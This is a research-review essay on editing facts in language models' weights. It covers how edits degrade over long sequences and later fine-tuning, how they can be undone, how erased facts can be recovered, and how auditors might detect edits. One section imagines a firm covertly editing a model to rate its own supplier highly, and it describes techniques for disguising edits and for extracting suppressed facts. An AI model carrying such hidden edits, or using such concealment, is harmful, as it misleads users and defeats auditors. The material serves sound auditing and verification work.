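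AlphaEdit's accuracy declines slowly as edits accumulate, which is an improvement, but its results depend on a setting that penalises large weight changes. With a low penalty, it scored 86.6% on single edits and 37.2% after the full sequence, compared with 65.0% and 66.7% when the penalty was ten times as high. An operator who tuned the editor on one edit at a time would therefore pick the setting that does worse over many edits. On Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, neither setting gave sequential results much above zero.

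Results also depend on which facts are edited. On a set of counterfactual edits about well-known subjects, AlphaEdit's reliability after the full sequence was 30.5%, and locality fell from 30.2% to 1.3%. Ren and colleagues also tested events, which each involve several facts, using another language model to split each event into triples before editing. After sequential editing, Llama 3.1 8B answered 14% of the questions about the events correctly, up from 7%, while its score on unrelated questions fell from 57% to 20%. With SCR, it scored 53% on the event questions and 51% on the unrelated ones.

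Ren and colleagues also gave the edited models SCR's retrieved notes, a test that is relevant to agents because they usually have notes as well as weights. Models that had collapsed under ROME or MEMIT still scored zero, because a broken model can't use a correct note. After the full AlphaEdit sequence, the model with notes had a reliability of 81.9%, compared with 84.4% for the unedited model with the same notes. The gap in portability was much larger, at 26.8% compared with 46.4%. Putting corrections into the weights therefore made the model worse at reasoning from corrections in its prompt, a problem that tests of the weights alone would not detect.

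Corrections retrieved by SCR don't last perfectly either. Their reliability fell as the store grew, from 95% with 100 facts to 85% with 1,000. SCR needed no editing time, whereas AlphaEdit took about 14 seconds per edit, but answering a question with SCR took roughly twice as long.

### How can a model reason its way back to the old fact?

Many agents run on reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before answering. Editing worked less well on the one that Ren and colleagues tested. After a series of sequential edits (probably about 100, judging by the round scores), ROME's reliability was 1%, AlphaEdit's was 46% and SCR's was 90%. AlphaEdit scored only 43% on single edits, so the length of the sequence wasn't its main problem. Its locality was 8.0%, compared with 15.5% for the unedited model.

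The failures the researchers examined suggest why. An edit makes the new answer likely at the point where the model would normally state it. A reasoning model then keeps writing, and each further step draws on associations the edit didn't change. One edit put the star Tau Herculis in a constellation called "Hornax". The model began with "Hornax", as intended, but then wrote that Hornax must be the name of the star, checked its reasoning and answered "Hercules", the old fact.

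Sometimes the reasoning leads to a new error instead. One edit changed the father of Eteocles, a figure from Greek myth, to "Dagobert". The model's reasoning started with "Dagobert?", cast doubt on that answer, misidentified Eteocles as a Frankish king and ended with Clovis I, which was neither the old answer nor the new one. After another edit, about the name of Kanye West's child, the model strayed from the question and discussed an invented film role.

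These cases involve obvious falsehoods, which a model has good reason to reject when they contradict the rest of its knowledge. It should be less likely to reject a true correction. But the model may have trained on years of text about Tim Cook running Apple and little or none about Ternus doing so. An agent could start its reasoning with Ternus, then recall Cook and switch back to the old answer. An auditor should therefore let the model reason at full length during tests, and read the reasoning as well as the final answer.

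### Do editors built for long sequences solve the problem?

In fairness, ROME and MEMIT were not designed for thousands of separate updates. *UltraEdit* (2025) presents an editor built for that purpose. It needs no extra training or store of past edits, and it uses "lifelong normalisation" to adjust its calculations as the model changes. The paper reports stable performance over up to 2 million edits, at more than seven times the speed of earlier methods and with less than a quarter of the memory.

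Two million edits is far beyond the point at which ROME and MEMIT fail, so the result is strong evidence that a weight editor can avoid soon wrecking its model. It is less clear what the edited model has retained. According to the paper's limitations section, the researchers used a language model as a judge only on ZsRE because it was expensive. They also didn't evaluate the edited models' performance at larger scales, such as after 2 million edits.

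That gap matters because easier scoring can make an editing method look better than it is, as Gu, Huang and colleagues found with UltraEdit after only 1,000 edits. A score can stay stable for 2 million edits and still overstate what the model has learned from each one. The firm would want to run the same strict tests at the start, middle and end of a long sequence of edits, on both edited and unedited facts.

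### Does an edit survive further training?

An agent's model may also change for reasons unrelated to editing. A firm might fine-tune it on a new task, for example, or add an adapter. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?*, edited several models, fine-tuned them on material unrelated to the edits, and tested the edited facts again. They covered 254 combinations of model, editor, number of edits and type of training. The table gives reliability on ZsRE for 1,000 edits, before and after full fine-tuning on common-sense questions:

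| Model | MEMIT, before | MEMIT, after | AlphaEdit, before | AlphaEdit, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 77.9% | 81.2% | 93.1% | 24.7% |
| GPT-J | 99.1% | 98.7% | 99.3% | 99.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 10.2% | 93.2% | 24.4% |

The scores apparently include partial credit, so they are probably too high, but the drops are still informative. Even an unedited model can give the new answer to about a quarter of ZsRE questions, so a score of about 24% may mean that hardly any edits survived. Yet almost all the edits to GPT-J survived the same treatment. Cheng and colleagues suggest that GPT-J's larger weight matrices may explain this, but they didn't test the idea.

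Adapters don't reliably protect edits either, even though they leave the original weights frozen. After adapter training on the same questions, AlphaEdit's score on Llama 2 fell from 93% to about 50%, still higher than after full fine-tuning. On GPT-J, adapters did more damage than full fine-tuning and lowered MEMIT's score from 99% to about 85%.

Cheng and colleagues offer an explanation for AlphaEdit's losses that implies a trade-off between durability and containment. AlphaEdit confines its changes to little-used directions, which also matter little to the new training task, so fine-tuning can undo the edits without raising its own error. The explanation is plausible but incomplete, because AlphaEdit's edits in GPT-J survived full fine-tuning.

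What the model learns next may also affect how well an edit lasts. In most of the six reported comparisons, fine-tuning on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require factual knowledge, erased more of the edits than fine-tuning on common-sense questions did. The largest difference was 14 points. An agent that regularly trains on its own sessions would learn facts of this kind, but the researchers did not test one.

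A firm that froze the edited layers and trained only the others might still lose the Apple edit. In Llama 2, the score fell from 100% to 60% when Cheng and colleagues trained only the unedited layers after 1,000 CounterFact edits with AlphaEdit. The edited layers' weights stayed the same, but an edit also depends on the layers around them, which had changed.

The researchers also conclude that training some layers erases more edits than training all of them, but this needs checking. Their comparison lists a score of 90.6% for Llama 2 after all-layer training, but the same figure appears in their main results for GPT-2 XL. The main results for Llama 2 range from 49% to 57%, which would reverse the conclusion.

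When fine-tuning erases an edit, the old fact doesn't always return. One edit changed where the engraver Laurent Cars worked from Paris to Philadelphia, but after fine-tuning the model's output was "London". Fine-tuning can also make a failed edit work. An edit to change the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue to English at first produced "United States", and the model gave "English" only after fine-tuning on something else. Cheng and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning had removed other edits that were interfering. An average score can hide such changes, so the firm would have to retest each important correction separately. If it tested only for Tim Cook's name, it would miss an agent that now wrote to some third person.

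An edit can also make later fine-tuning less effective, even if it seems harmless at first. Edited models generally gained somewhat less from fine-tuning than unedited ones did, although the effect varied widely between models.

Besides fine-tuning models, operators also quantise them, which means storing each weight with fewer bits to save memory, and merge them by combining the weights of several versions. Cheng and colleagues studied neither. Since an edit can make small changes to many weights, the rounding in quantisation could plausibly erase part of it, and merging with an unedited version could dilute it. Until someone measures these effects for the editor being used, the firm should treat any new weights file as untested.

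### Which models does this evidence cover?

Nearly all these results come from small models. Yang and colleagues tested models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, and Cheng and colleagues went up to 8 billion. Ren and colleagues mostly tested models of 7 and 8 billion but added two larger ones. On Llama 2 13B, AlphaEdit's reliability fell from 38% on single edits to 28% after the full ZsRE sequence, and its locality fell from 12.6% to 2.4%. On Qwen3 14B, ROME's reliability fell from 68% to 0.1%, while SCR reached 85%. Ren and colleagues report no AlphaEdit results for Qwen3 14B.

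KnowledgeSmith tested AlphaEdit on models of up to 123 billion parameters, and Slocum and colleagues used it on a 70-billion-parameter model, but neither study was about whether edits survive thousands of other edits or later training. Larger models might have more room for edits that don't interfere with one another. Cheng and colleagues say that larger models are more robust, but their figures hardly support a simple trend, because GPT-J kept its edits better than the slightly larger Llama 2 7B.

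The choice of models may also make editing methods look better than they are. Cheng and colleagues tried a DeepSeek model but left it out of the fine-tuning tests because editing worked so poorly on it. Reliability was 20% after 1,000 edits and 0.4% after 10,000. A published average therefore excludes at least one model on which editing mostly failed. The relevant evidence for the letter-writing agent would be a test on the exact model it runs, with the firm's own settings and at least as many edits as the firm expects to make.

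## Can an edit be undone?

If the firm with the letter-writing agent had edited its model as soon as Apple made its announcement in April, the agent would have written to the wrong man for at least four months, until John Ternus took over. Once somebody noticed, the firm would have wanted to undo the edit, and then to make it again in September. It could have tried any of four kinds of rollback:

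| Kind of rollback | What the operator needs | What comes back | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore a saved copy | The old weights | The earlier model, exactly | It discards later edits too |
| Subtract the stored $\Delta W$ | $\Delta W$ | The earlier model, apart from rounding, if no other edit followed | Later edits stop fitting |
| Edit the old fact back in | The old fact and an editor | The old answer | The second edit has side effects of its own |
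| Infer the old state from the edited weights | Only the edited model | An approximation of the earlier answers | Other edits may disappear as well |

A saved copy gives the strongest assurance that an edit has been undone, because an auditor can compare the restored file with the old one bit by bit. The operator only has to keep the matrices that the editor changed. For a ROME edit to GPT-J, that is one matrix of about 67 million numbers, or 134 megabytes at 16 bits each. Storing $\Delta W$ instead takes only about 20,000 numbers, but adding it and then subtracting it in 16-bit arithmetic can leave small rounding differences, so the result may not match the old file exactly.

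Rolling back the weights changes only the model. If the agent had saved a note in May saying that Ternus runs Apple, the note would still be in its external memory after the rollback, and the agent could keep using it. The firm would also need to search the agent's notes for anything written while the edit was in place.

### Removing one edit from a sequence

Subtracting an edit undoes it perfectly only if it is the latest one. The two-dimensional example shows why. The matrix $W$ started as the identity, and the edit gave Apple's key, $(1, 0)$, the new value $(0, 1)$. The edit also changed the output for a similar company, whose key is $(0.8, 0.6)$, from $(0.8, 0.6)$ to $(0, 1.4)$.

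Suppose the firm next corrects a fact about the similar company, and the editor picks $(0.6, 0.8)$ as the new value. The editor starts from the current output, so the correction is $(0.6, 0.8) - (0, 1.4) = (0.6, -0.6)$, and the second weight change is

$$\Delta W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 \\ -0.6 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.48 & 0.36 \\ -0.48 & -0.36 \end{pmatrix}$$

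With both changes in place, the similar company gets exactly $(0.6, 0.8)$. Now the firm subtracts the Apple edit, $\Delta W_1$, and leaves the second edit alone:

$$(W + \Delta W_2)\begin{pmatrix} 0.8 \\ 0.6 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.4 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The second fact misses its value by $(0.8, -0.8)$, which is the spillover from the Apple edit with its sign reversed. The second edit corrected for that spillover, and the correction stays in the weights after the spillover is gone. The size of the miss doesn't depend on which value the editor picked for the second company.

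Apple's output doesn't return to its original value either. It was $(1, 0)$ before any edit and is $(1.48, -0.48)$ after the subtraction, because the second edit also changed the output for Apple's key.

To get the model it would have had without the Apple edit, the firm has to restore the weights from before that edit and recompute the second one. The correction is then only $(0.6, 0.8) - (0.8, 0.6) = (-0.2, 0.2)$, which points in the opposite direction from the recorded correction. In a real model, the new value would probably also be slightly different without the Apple edit, because ROME finds each new value by running the whole model.

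To roll back one edit exactly, the firm would therefore have to replay all the later ones. Ren and colleagues measured 14 seconds per edit for AlphaEdit, so replaying 1,000 edits would take about four hours. The firm would need every request in its original order, along with the editor's settings. If it had used MEMIT in batches, it would have to recompute the batch that contained the Apple fact and every batch after it. Replaying the edits also produces new matrices that nobody has tested, so the test results in the old edit records don't apply to them.

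If a replay is too much trouble, the firm can at least multiply $\Delta W_1$ by the keys of its later edits to find which facts the subtraction would shift most, and then retest those facts.

### Editing the old fact back in

An operator who kept neither the old weights nor $\Delta W$ can still use the editor to make the reverse change, from John Ternus to Tim Cook. In *On Reversibility as Language Model Behavioral Property in Parametric Knowledge Editing*, Caddeo, Sanguinetti and Atzori (2026) tested how well this works on 1,000 CounterFact records. They made an edit, made the reverse edit on top of it, and reset the model before the next case. For MEMIT, they did the same with batches of edits. They also tried fine-tuning a single layer of GPT-J, though memory problems cut that test to 859 cases.

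They call a model reversible if it behaves much like the original model after the reverse edit, even if the weights differ. The table gives their results. "Neighbours" is the share of questions about similar subjects for which the model still prefers the right answer, and the last column is the median rise in perplexity over the unedited model.

| | Prefers the old answer after reversal | Same, on rewordings | Neighbours, after edit and after reversal | Perplexity rise, after edit and after reversal |
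|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 99.9% | 96.1% | 75.6%, 78.4% | 0.008%, 0.008% |
| ROME, GPT-J | 99.9% | 97.9% | 79.0%, 83.9% | 0.010%, 0.038% |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 98.9% | 96.2% | 77.0%, 78.4% | 0.008%, 0.015% |
| MEMIT, GPT-J | 99.7% | 98.3% | 81.3%, 83.5% | 0.027%, 0.032% |
| Fine-tuning, GPT-J | 100% | 99.5% | 10.2%, 99.3% | 2.1%, 7.9% |

Undoing an edit restored the old answer almost every time. It is harder to judge whether the model as a whole returned to how it was before the edit, because Caddeo and colleagues publish no accuracy scores for the unedited models, only perplexity relative to the unedited model.

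Meng and colleagues found that unedited GPT-J already preferred the false answer for about 16% of CounterFact's records. If the sample of 1,000 is similar, fully undoing the edits would leave the model preferring the true answer in about 84% of cases. The 99.9% is well above that, so for roughly one fact in six, the reverse edit apparently taught the model a true answer that it hadn't preferred before. Few operators would object to this second correction, but it doesn't restore the model's original behavior.

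The fine-tuning result is an extreme case of the same thing. The old object is the right answer for all the neighbours, so a model that has learned to give it for every prompt will pass. The jump from 10% to 99% looks much more like the result of such overgeneralisation than of a repair, and the rise in perplexity also suggests this. Some of ROME's smaller gain on GPT-J could have the same cause. On GPT-2 XL, however, the score after reversal is 78.4%, very close to the 78.1% that Meng and colleagues measured before any edit.

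In four of the five rows, the reverse edit moved perplexity further from its original value. The changes are tiny for ROME and MEMIT, but they are consistent with each edit having its own side effects.

ROME also broke both models in the same four of the 1,000 cases, whose subjects were Chicago, Arthur, Moscow and Bay. Caddeo and colleagues suggest that geographical relations are the cause, since a city can have several twin cities and a country contains many places. But all four subjects are also single words at the start of the prompt, a pattern that Yang and colleagues linked to collapse in 2024.

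Reverse editing didn't repair any of these models. Averaged over the two, perplexity for the Chicago case fell from about 1.4 million to 75,000, still far above the collapse threshold of 1,000. For Arthur it rose from about 28,000 to 18 million. MEMIT caused no collapses. An operator who uses ROME and keeps no copy of the old weights therefore risks a collapse that reverse editing can't repair.

Both models are old, and Caddeo and colleagues tested only one edit, or one batch of edits, followed by one reversal. They leave longer sequences of edits and reversals, and larger models, to future work.

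### Changing the same fact repeatedly

The firm's plan for Apple involves three changes: from Cook to Ternus in April, back to Cook, and to Ternus again in September. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* includes an experiment with a similar structure. Gu, Huang and colleagues edited their 1,000 facts in three rounds, each on top of the last. The first round installed the correct answers, the second replaced them with false ones, and the third put the correct answers back. After each round, they repeated their multiple-choice test and counted how often the model chose that round's answer:

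| | Round 1: correct answer | Round 2: false answer | Round 3: correct answer again |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 79.4% | 56.6% | 56.8% |
| RLEdit | 41.9% | 8.4% | 27.8% |
| UltraEdit | 37.3% | 8.0% | 34.2% |

The target answers in the third round are exactly the same as in the first, yet AlphaEdit scores 23 points lower. RLEdit ends up below the unedited model's 33.7%. Gu and colleagues conclude that repeated edits leave residues in the weights that permanently reduce an operator's ability to reverse those edits.

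The scores fell, but the evidence doesn't support the word "permanently". By the third round the model had received 3,000 edits, and AlphaEdit's edits hold less well as their number grows, even when they concern different facts. Separating the effect of contradictory edits from the effect of the number of edits would have required a comparison model with 3,000 edits that never contradicted one another.

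The restored facts were weaker when the model answered unaided, but they held up slightly better against contrary documents. When the prompt contained a passage supporting the model's original answer, AlphaEdit's score rose from 5.9% after the first round to 13.5% after the third. With a passage supporting a different wrong answer, it rose from 53.6% to 60.8%.

Caddeo and colleagues found that reversal works in 99.9% of cases, while Gu and colleagues found lasting damage, because their tests were very different. The first study used CounterFact's lenient original scoring, which only compares the probabilities of the old and new answers, while the second required the model to pick the answer from a list. The first also mostly reset the model after each edit and its reversal, whereas the second accumulated thousands of edits. The two studies used different editors and models as well.

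The most important difference between the studies may be which answer each edit was meant to restore. A reverse edit in CounterFact restores a true statement that the model's training already supports. In the three-round experiment, the answer restored in the third round came from an earlier edit. The unedited model had given a different answer, which no round was meant to restore. Going back to Cook is therefore closer to the easier CounterFact case, while installing Ternus a second time is closer to the harder three-round case.

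The firm can avoid the hard case by restoring a copy of the weights saved before the earlier edit, then making the September edit on that copy.

### Undoing edits without any records

Sometimes there is no copy and no log, for instance because the firm obtained an edited model from someone else. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* tests whether the edited weights alone are enough to get the old answers back. (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues also use the weights to work out what the new answer was, which bears on outside verification.)

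Their method relies on singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into a sum of rank-one pieces ordered from largest to smallest. ROME's $\Delta W$ is also a rank-one matrix, and it has to be strong to override the old answer, so it tends to be among the largest pieces. In GPT-2 XL, the largest piece pointed in almost the same direction as $\Delta W$, with a similarity of 0.98 out of 1. The researchers delete the largest pieces and keep the rest.

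A test of this method on 310 ROME edits per model checked whether the next token matched the unedited model's. In GPT-2 XL, deleting 11 pieces restored the original token in 94% of cases. The best results were 80% for both GPT-J and Llama 3 8B, and 63% for Qwen2.5 7B. Deleting pieces removed the new answer more reliably than it restored the old one, although about a quarter of the new answers remained in Qwen2.5. One edit had made Nissan the creator of the BMW 5 Series, and the model still wrote "Nissan" after the attempted reversal.

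AlphaEdit's changes are harder to remove because they avoid the directions that stand out. In Llama 3 8B, the best result was 64%, which required deleting 2,162 pieces, more than half the total, from each edited matrix. The score was about the same after 1,000 edits. Youssef and colleagues found no loss of general ability after reversal, but they tested this on ROME edits with only 15 pieces deleted. A model that has lost over half the pieces of several matrices might perform worse.

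Checking only the first token is also a lenient test. Llama 3 originally continued "Tim Tebow plays" with "for the New York Mets", and after the reversal it wrote "for the New York Jets". Both continuations start with "for", so this would count as a success.

In practice, nobody can tell how many pieces to delete without knowing the original answers. The researchers report the best number for each model after comparing the results with the unedited model. The choice can matter a great deal. For edits to GPT-J with MEND, deleting one piece restored 71% of the original tokens, and deleting two restored 11%.

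In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) looked for a single intervention that would reverse any edit by ROME or MEMIT. They trained a mask that sets some of the weights in an edited matrix to zero, using up to 3,000 known edits and requiring the same mask to work for all of them. They then applied it to edits of facts not used in training.

Across three models, masks that removed between 4.5% and 15.3% of a layer's weights made the model prefer the old answer for 68% to 82% of the unseen edits. Its top prediction matched the unedited model's in 60% to 78% of cases. But the masks didn't fully restore the original models. In Llama 3.2 3B, perplexity rose from 9.5 before editing to 10.8 after MEMIT and 12.5 with the mask. The test facts also came from the same ten relations as the training facts, so the masks might work less well on other kinds of facts.

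### Undoing some edits and keeping others

Deleting the largest pieces of a matrix removes every edit in it, including the good ones. A firm with 100 corrections in its model might want to withdraw 50 and keep the rest. In *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to undo selected edits without the original model or the full list of edits. Their method needs the subject and relation of each fact to be undone, but not the old answer.

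An optimiser shrinks individual numbers within the largest pieces instead of deleting whole pieces. It chooses which numbers to shrink so that the model's answers on the selected facts approach those of a model with all edits removed. It also penalises changes at any token other than the subject's last token, where ROME and similar editors act.

These are the results for AlphaEdit on Llama 3 8B after 100 CounterFact edits. The figures give the share of facts for which the next token matched:

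| | 50 facts to undo: match with the original model | 50 facts to keep: match with the edited model |
|---|---|---|
| Before any reversal | 26% | 100% |
| Removing all edits | 51% | 35% |
| Editing the 50 facts again | 51% | 79% |
| Selective reversal | 50% | 57% |

Selective reversal undid about half of what it was meant to undo and changed the next token for 43% of the facts it was meant to keep. It could hardly have undone more, because its target is the model with all edits removed, and that model matched the original only 51% of the time.

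Results were better with ROME on the same model and dataset, where 76% of the undone facts matched the original and 84% of the kept ones stayed the same. Jiang and colleagues take results like these as evidence that separate edits occupy mostly separate numbers in the matrix when there aren't too many edits. That seems reasonable for ROME, which changes a single layer, but the AlphaEdit result fits the idea much less well.

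The third row shows a simple alternative, re-editing, in which the researchers used AlphaEdit to edit the 50 facts back towards the same estimated target. On CounterFact, this generally kept more of the other edits than their own method, selective reversal, but on ZsRE it kept fewer. With AlphaEdit on Mistral 7B, for example, selective reversal kept 90% of the other ZsRE edits and re-editing kept 71%, while both undid nearly all of the selected ones. The researchers suggest that re-editing does more damage when several facts share a subject.

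An operator with proper edit records wouldn't have to estimate the target, because the records contain the old answers. These methods are a fallback for a model with an unknown history and don't fully replace a log.

### What remains of the old fact

An old answer can be recovered from a model whose edited weights now produce a different one. Holmov and colleagues argue that editors such as ROME and MEMIT suppress the old fact rather than overwrite it. The edited layer adds an unusually strong signal, and the attention parts of later layers give that signal too much weight. The later feed-forward parts still process the subject much as they did before the edit.

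They offer two kinds of evidence. When they broke the model's output down by layer, the edited and unedited models differed mainly in what the later attention modules contributed, and the mask removed this difference. ROME's success rate also dropped from 98% to 38% when they left the mask in place during new edits. This supports their account, but the mechanism can't be strictly necessary, because more than a third of the edits still succeeded.

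The strongest argument for suppression is that the researchers tested the mask on facts it wasn't trained on. The mask couldn't have contained the answers, so they must have come from what was left of the model.

*The Truth Beneath the Tokens* extends this argument to the prompt with MEMENTO, a method that only adds a learned signal before the question. The researchers trained the signal on 1,000 edited facts and tested it on 1,000 others. With the signal, the edited model's top prediction matched the unedited model's for 80% of the test facts on average, and for 85% with AlphaEdit on Llama 3 8B.

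That version of the signal consists of numbers that an ordinary user can't type into a chat window. A version made of ordinary text recovered 49%. Training the signal requires access to the model's weights and to the unedited model, but using it requires neither. A signal trained on models changed by one editor also worked on models changed by another. *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* also cites earlier work that recovered old answers just by splitting the same question into tokens differently.

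An edit can stop a model from giving an answer without making the answer unrecoverable. The old fact need not have survived intact for the answer to be recovered. For example, some of CounterFact's questions ask for a person's mother tongue, which a model could often work out again from the person's name. In models edited with MEMIT, the signal reduced the edit's contribution by 64% to 87%, but the reduction was similar for facts that MEMENTO failed to recover, so it can't fully explain the recovery.

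An edit is easier to undo if most of what supported the old answer is still in the model, because a reverse edit then only has to make that answer accessible again. This may be why MEMIT's reverse edits to GPT-2 XL carried over to 96% of rewordings, while the original edits carried over to only 81%. ROME's reverse edits showed no such advantage, but its original edits had already carried over to nearly all rewordings.

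An edit that can be undone is a problem when the goal is erasure. Suppose a client asks the firm to remove a home address that the model learned in training, and the firm uses an edit to replace it with a neutral answer. The edit might pass the usual tests, but someone with the right prompt could still get the address out, and it makes no difference to the client whether the model retrieves the address or reconstructs it.

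The two aims also conflict in the firm's own records. A saved copy of the original weights still contains the address, and anyone with the edited model and $\Delta W$ can rebuild those weights by subtraction. The edit record may also list the address in plain text as the old object. Whatever the law requires, the firm would have to delete these records to make the erasure final, and it would then lose the only exact ways of undoing the edit.

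## Can an outsider verify what was edited?

Suppose the firm with the letter-writing agent shows an auditor the record of one edit, which changed Tim Cook to John Ternus. The firm has also secretly made a second edit, so that the model gives an excellent safety rating for Larkmoor, a fictional supplier that the firm partly owns. Larkmoor's actual rating is poor. The firm made both edits with ROME, in the same matrix.

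The auditor wants to know whether the deployed model is the one in the record, whether the firm edited anything else, and whether the Apple edit had the effect the firm claims. How much the auditor can find out depends mostly on what they have access to. An auditor with the weights from before and after the edits can find the Larkmoor edit by subtracting one set from the other. An auditor with only the edited weights has to look for traces of editing, and one who can only question the agent will probably miss the edit.

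### With the weights from before and after

Comparing two weight files immediately shows whether they differ, and *Identifying Knowledge Editing Types in Large Language Models* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2024) calls this case trivial. When the auditor subtracts the $\Delta W$ in the Apple record from the actual difference between the files, the whole Larkmoor edit remains.

The firm could try to prevent this by recording the sum of both changes as the $\Delta W$ of the Apple edit. To rule that out, the auditor has to rerun ROME on the Apple request.

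Checking the rank of the recorded matrix is quicker. One ROME edit has rank one, and two edits to the same matrix normally have rank two. *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (Sun, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses the rank to count the facts in a batch. The count is right if no key is a linear combination of the other keys and no correction is a linear combination of the other corrections. The toy example doesn't meet this condition. Its two corrections, $(-1, 1)$ and $(0.6, -0.6)$, lie along the same line, so the sum of the two edits has rank one. Two corrections are very unlikely to line up like this in a layer with thousands of dimensions.

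Two edits to the same subject are a more serious exception. ROME's key depends on the subject and the random texts but not on the relation. If the firm's hidden edit had been about Apple's own safety record, and the firm had reused the same texts, both edits would have had the same key and their sum would still have had rank one.

Sun and colleagues can also work out which subjects an operator edited, given a list of candidates that includes them. The rows of ROME's $\Delta W$ don't point along the key itself, because the formula multiplies the key by $C^{-1}$. Multiplying by the covariance $C$ undoes this:

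$$\Delta W\,C = \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,k_*^\top}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}$$

Every row is now a multiple of the edited subject's key. In the toy example with the Wikipedia covariance, the rows of $\Delta W$ are multiples of $(1, -1.02)$, and after the multiplication they are multiples of $(1, 0)$, Apple's key.

With a batch of $N$ edits, each row is a mixture of the $N$ keys. The researchers compute a key $k$ for every candidate subject and measure how much of it lies in the space that the rows span:

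$$\rho = \frac{\lVert V_N^\top k \rVert}{\lVert k \rVert}$$

The columns of $V_N$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the space. A candidate scores 1 if its key lies entirely inside that space and 0 if its key is perpendicular to it. The $N$ candidates with the highest scores are the suspects.

Sun and colleagues tested this by using MEMIT and AlphaEdit to write batches of 10, 50 and 100 facts into three models of six to eight billion parameters. On average, between 93% and 100% of the edited subjects were among the suspects. To find the relation, they ran each candidate wording through both models and looked for the sharpest drop in uncertainty about the next token. For MEMIT on CounterFact, the true wording ranked first for 35% to 57% of the subjects and in the top 20 for 94% to 99%. On ZsRE, the figures were 4% to 40% and 55% to 90%. Once the auditor has the subject and the relation,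 they can prompt both models with them and see that Larkmoor's rating changed from poor to excellent.

The researchers present their method as an attack because it also exposes what an edit was meant to erase. For batches of 100 MEMIT edits, it recovered the original answer within 20 guesses in 42% to 81% of cases. An operator who has replaced a client's home address therefore has a legitimate reason to disguise the edit. Sun and colleagues do this by mixing the keys of unrelated subjects into $\Delta W$ while keeping its effect on the edited subjects the same. With 100 MEMIT edits in Llama 3 8B, the average rank of the true subjects on the candidate list went from 51, which is almost perfect, to 394. The edits worked as well as before, although a stronger disguise damaged them.

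Sun and colleagues prove that nobody can tell from $\Delta W$ alone whether the operator used this disguise. But the disguise doesn't change the rank of $\Delta W$, so the firm couldn't use it to make two edits look like one. If the disguise had been used, an auditor who reran the declared edit would also get a matrix different from $\Delta W$.

### With only the edited weights

If the firm built its agent on an open model, the auditor can download the original and make the same comparison. If the original is private or unknown, the auditor has to find signs of editing in the edited model itself.

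Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2024) introduced this task in *Has this Fact been Edited?*. Their detector takes a question about a fact and classifies the model's answer as edited or unedited. They made 1,000 edits to GPT-2 XL and GPT-J with each of four editors, on both ZsRE and CounterFact, and kept the successful ones. They also reworded the questions, since an auditor wouldn't know the operator's wording. They then trained a simple classifier on 126 examples, half of them edits. For each question, they gave it the model's internal state at the last token and the model's 1,000 highest next-token probabilities.

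The F1 score is high only if the classifier catches most edits and raises few false alarms. It was 91% to 98% for ROME and 74% to 89% for MEMIT, but only 54% to 81% for MEND and 62% to 76% for MALMEN, a learned editor that handles large batches. As a control, the same classifier applied to unedited models scored 46% to 50%. The main sign of an edit is overconfidence. ROME makes a model unusually sure of the new answer, whereas MEND also raises its confidence in unedited facts and MALMEN changes confidence only slightly.

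The detector worked about as well on instruction-tuned versions of the models as on the base versions it was trained on, so an auditor could train it on their own edits to a related model. It usually worked on an unfamiliar dataset too. But for edits made with MALMEN, a detector trained on ZsRE scored only 26% on CounterFact with GPT-J and 7% with GPT-2 XL. The researchers also assume that the auditor knows which editor the operator used.

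Even the best of these scores would mean many false alarms. For ROME edits to GPT-J on ZsRE, the detector caught 97.4% of the edits, and 98.6% of the facts it flagged were real edits. If the test contained equal numbers of edited and unedited facts, as the control scores suggest, the detector wrongly flagged about 1.4% of the unedited ones. An auditor who checked 10,000 facts, including those about Apple and Larkmoor, would get about 140 false alarms along with the two real edits. The detector can flag the Larkmoor edit only if somebody thinks to ask about Larkmoor. To reverse edits selectively, Jiang and colleagues need to know which facts to undo, and they assume that a detector of this kind has already found them.

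Li and colleagues used classifiers to sort material into factual updates, four kinds of harmful edit (misinformation, bias, offensive content and content that encourages harmful behaviour) and unedited material. The average F1 was 0.745 across four models and three editors (GRACE, UnKE and a form of fine-tuning). It is doubtful how much of this came from traces of editing, because with the fine-tuning editor, a classifier that used only text scored 0.75 to 0.82, almost as high as the best classifiers that used internal states (0.77 to 0.84). Offensive text is recognisable as offensive regardless of how it got into the model. The Larkmoor edit reads like an ordinary fact, so a classifier of this kind could easily mistake it for a routine update.

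These detectors all need a list of facts to check. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* presents EditScope, a method that doesn't. Youssef and colleagues first make their own edits to the same base model. They insert each edited matrix into the model in turn, feed in five meaningless tokens, and train another part of the model to output that edit's new object. When they then insert a matrix from an unknown edit, the model should output the new object without being asked about the edited fact. They trained on 600 matrices and tested on 300 others, each with a single successful edit.

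The table sets these results beside those of the earlier detector. The two studies used partly different models, and the columns measure different things.

| Editor | Telling whether a given fact is an edit (F1) | Naming the new object from the weights (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 91–98% | 91–99% |
| MEMIT | 74–89% | 66–91% |
| MEND | 54–81% | over 99% |
| MALMEN | 62–76% | not tested |
| AlphaEdit | not tested | 2–3% |

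MEND's edits are hard to detect in a model's behaviour but easy to trace in its weights. AlphaEdit's edits were almost untraceable, and Youssef and colleagues attribute this to the new object being less strongly present in the edited model. A firm that chose AlphaEdit because its edits last longer would therefore have the editor whose edits are hardest for an outsider to trace.

Every test involved one edit, so it is unclear what EditScope would output for a matrix that contains both the Apple and the Larkmoor edits. The auditor could subtract the declared $\Delta W$, which leaves a matrix with only the Larkmoor edit. Even then, EditScope would at best produce the word "excellent", without identifying who or what is excellent. A separate classifier predicts the relation from a ROME-edited matrix. Its accuracy was 92% to 99% with two possible relations, but only 27% to 65% with 30.

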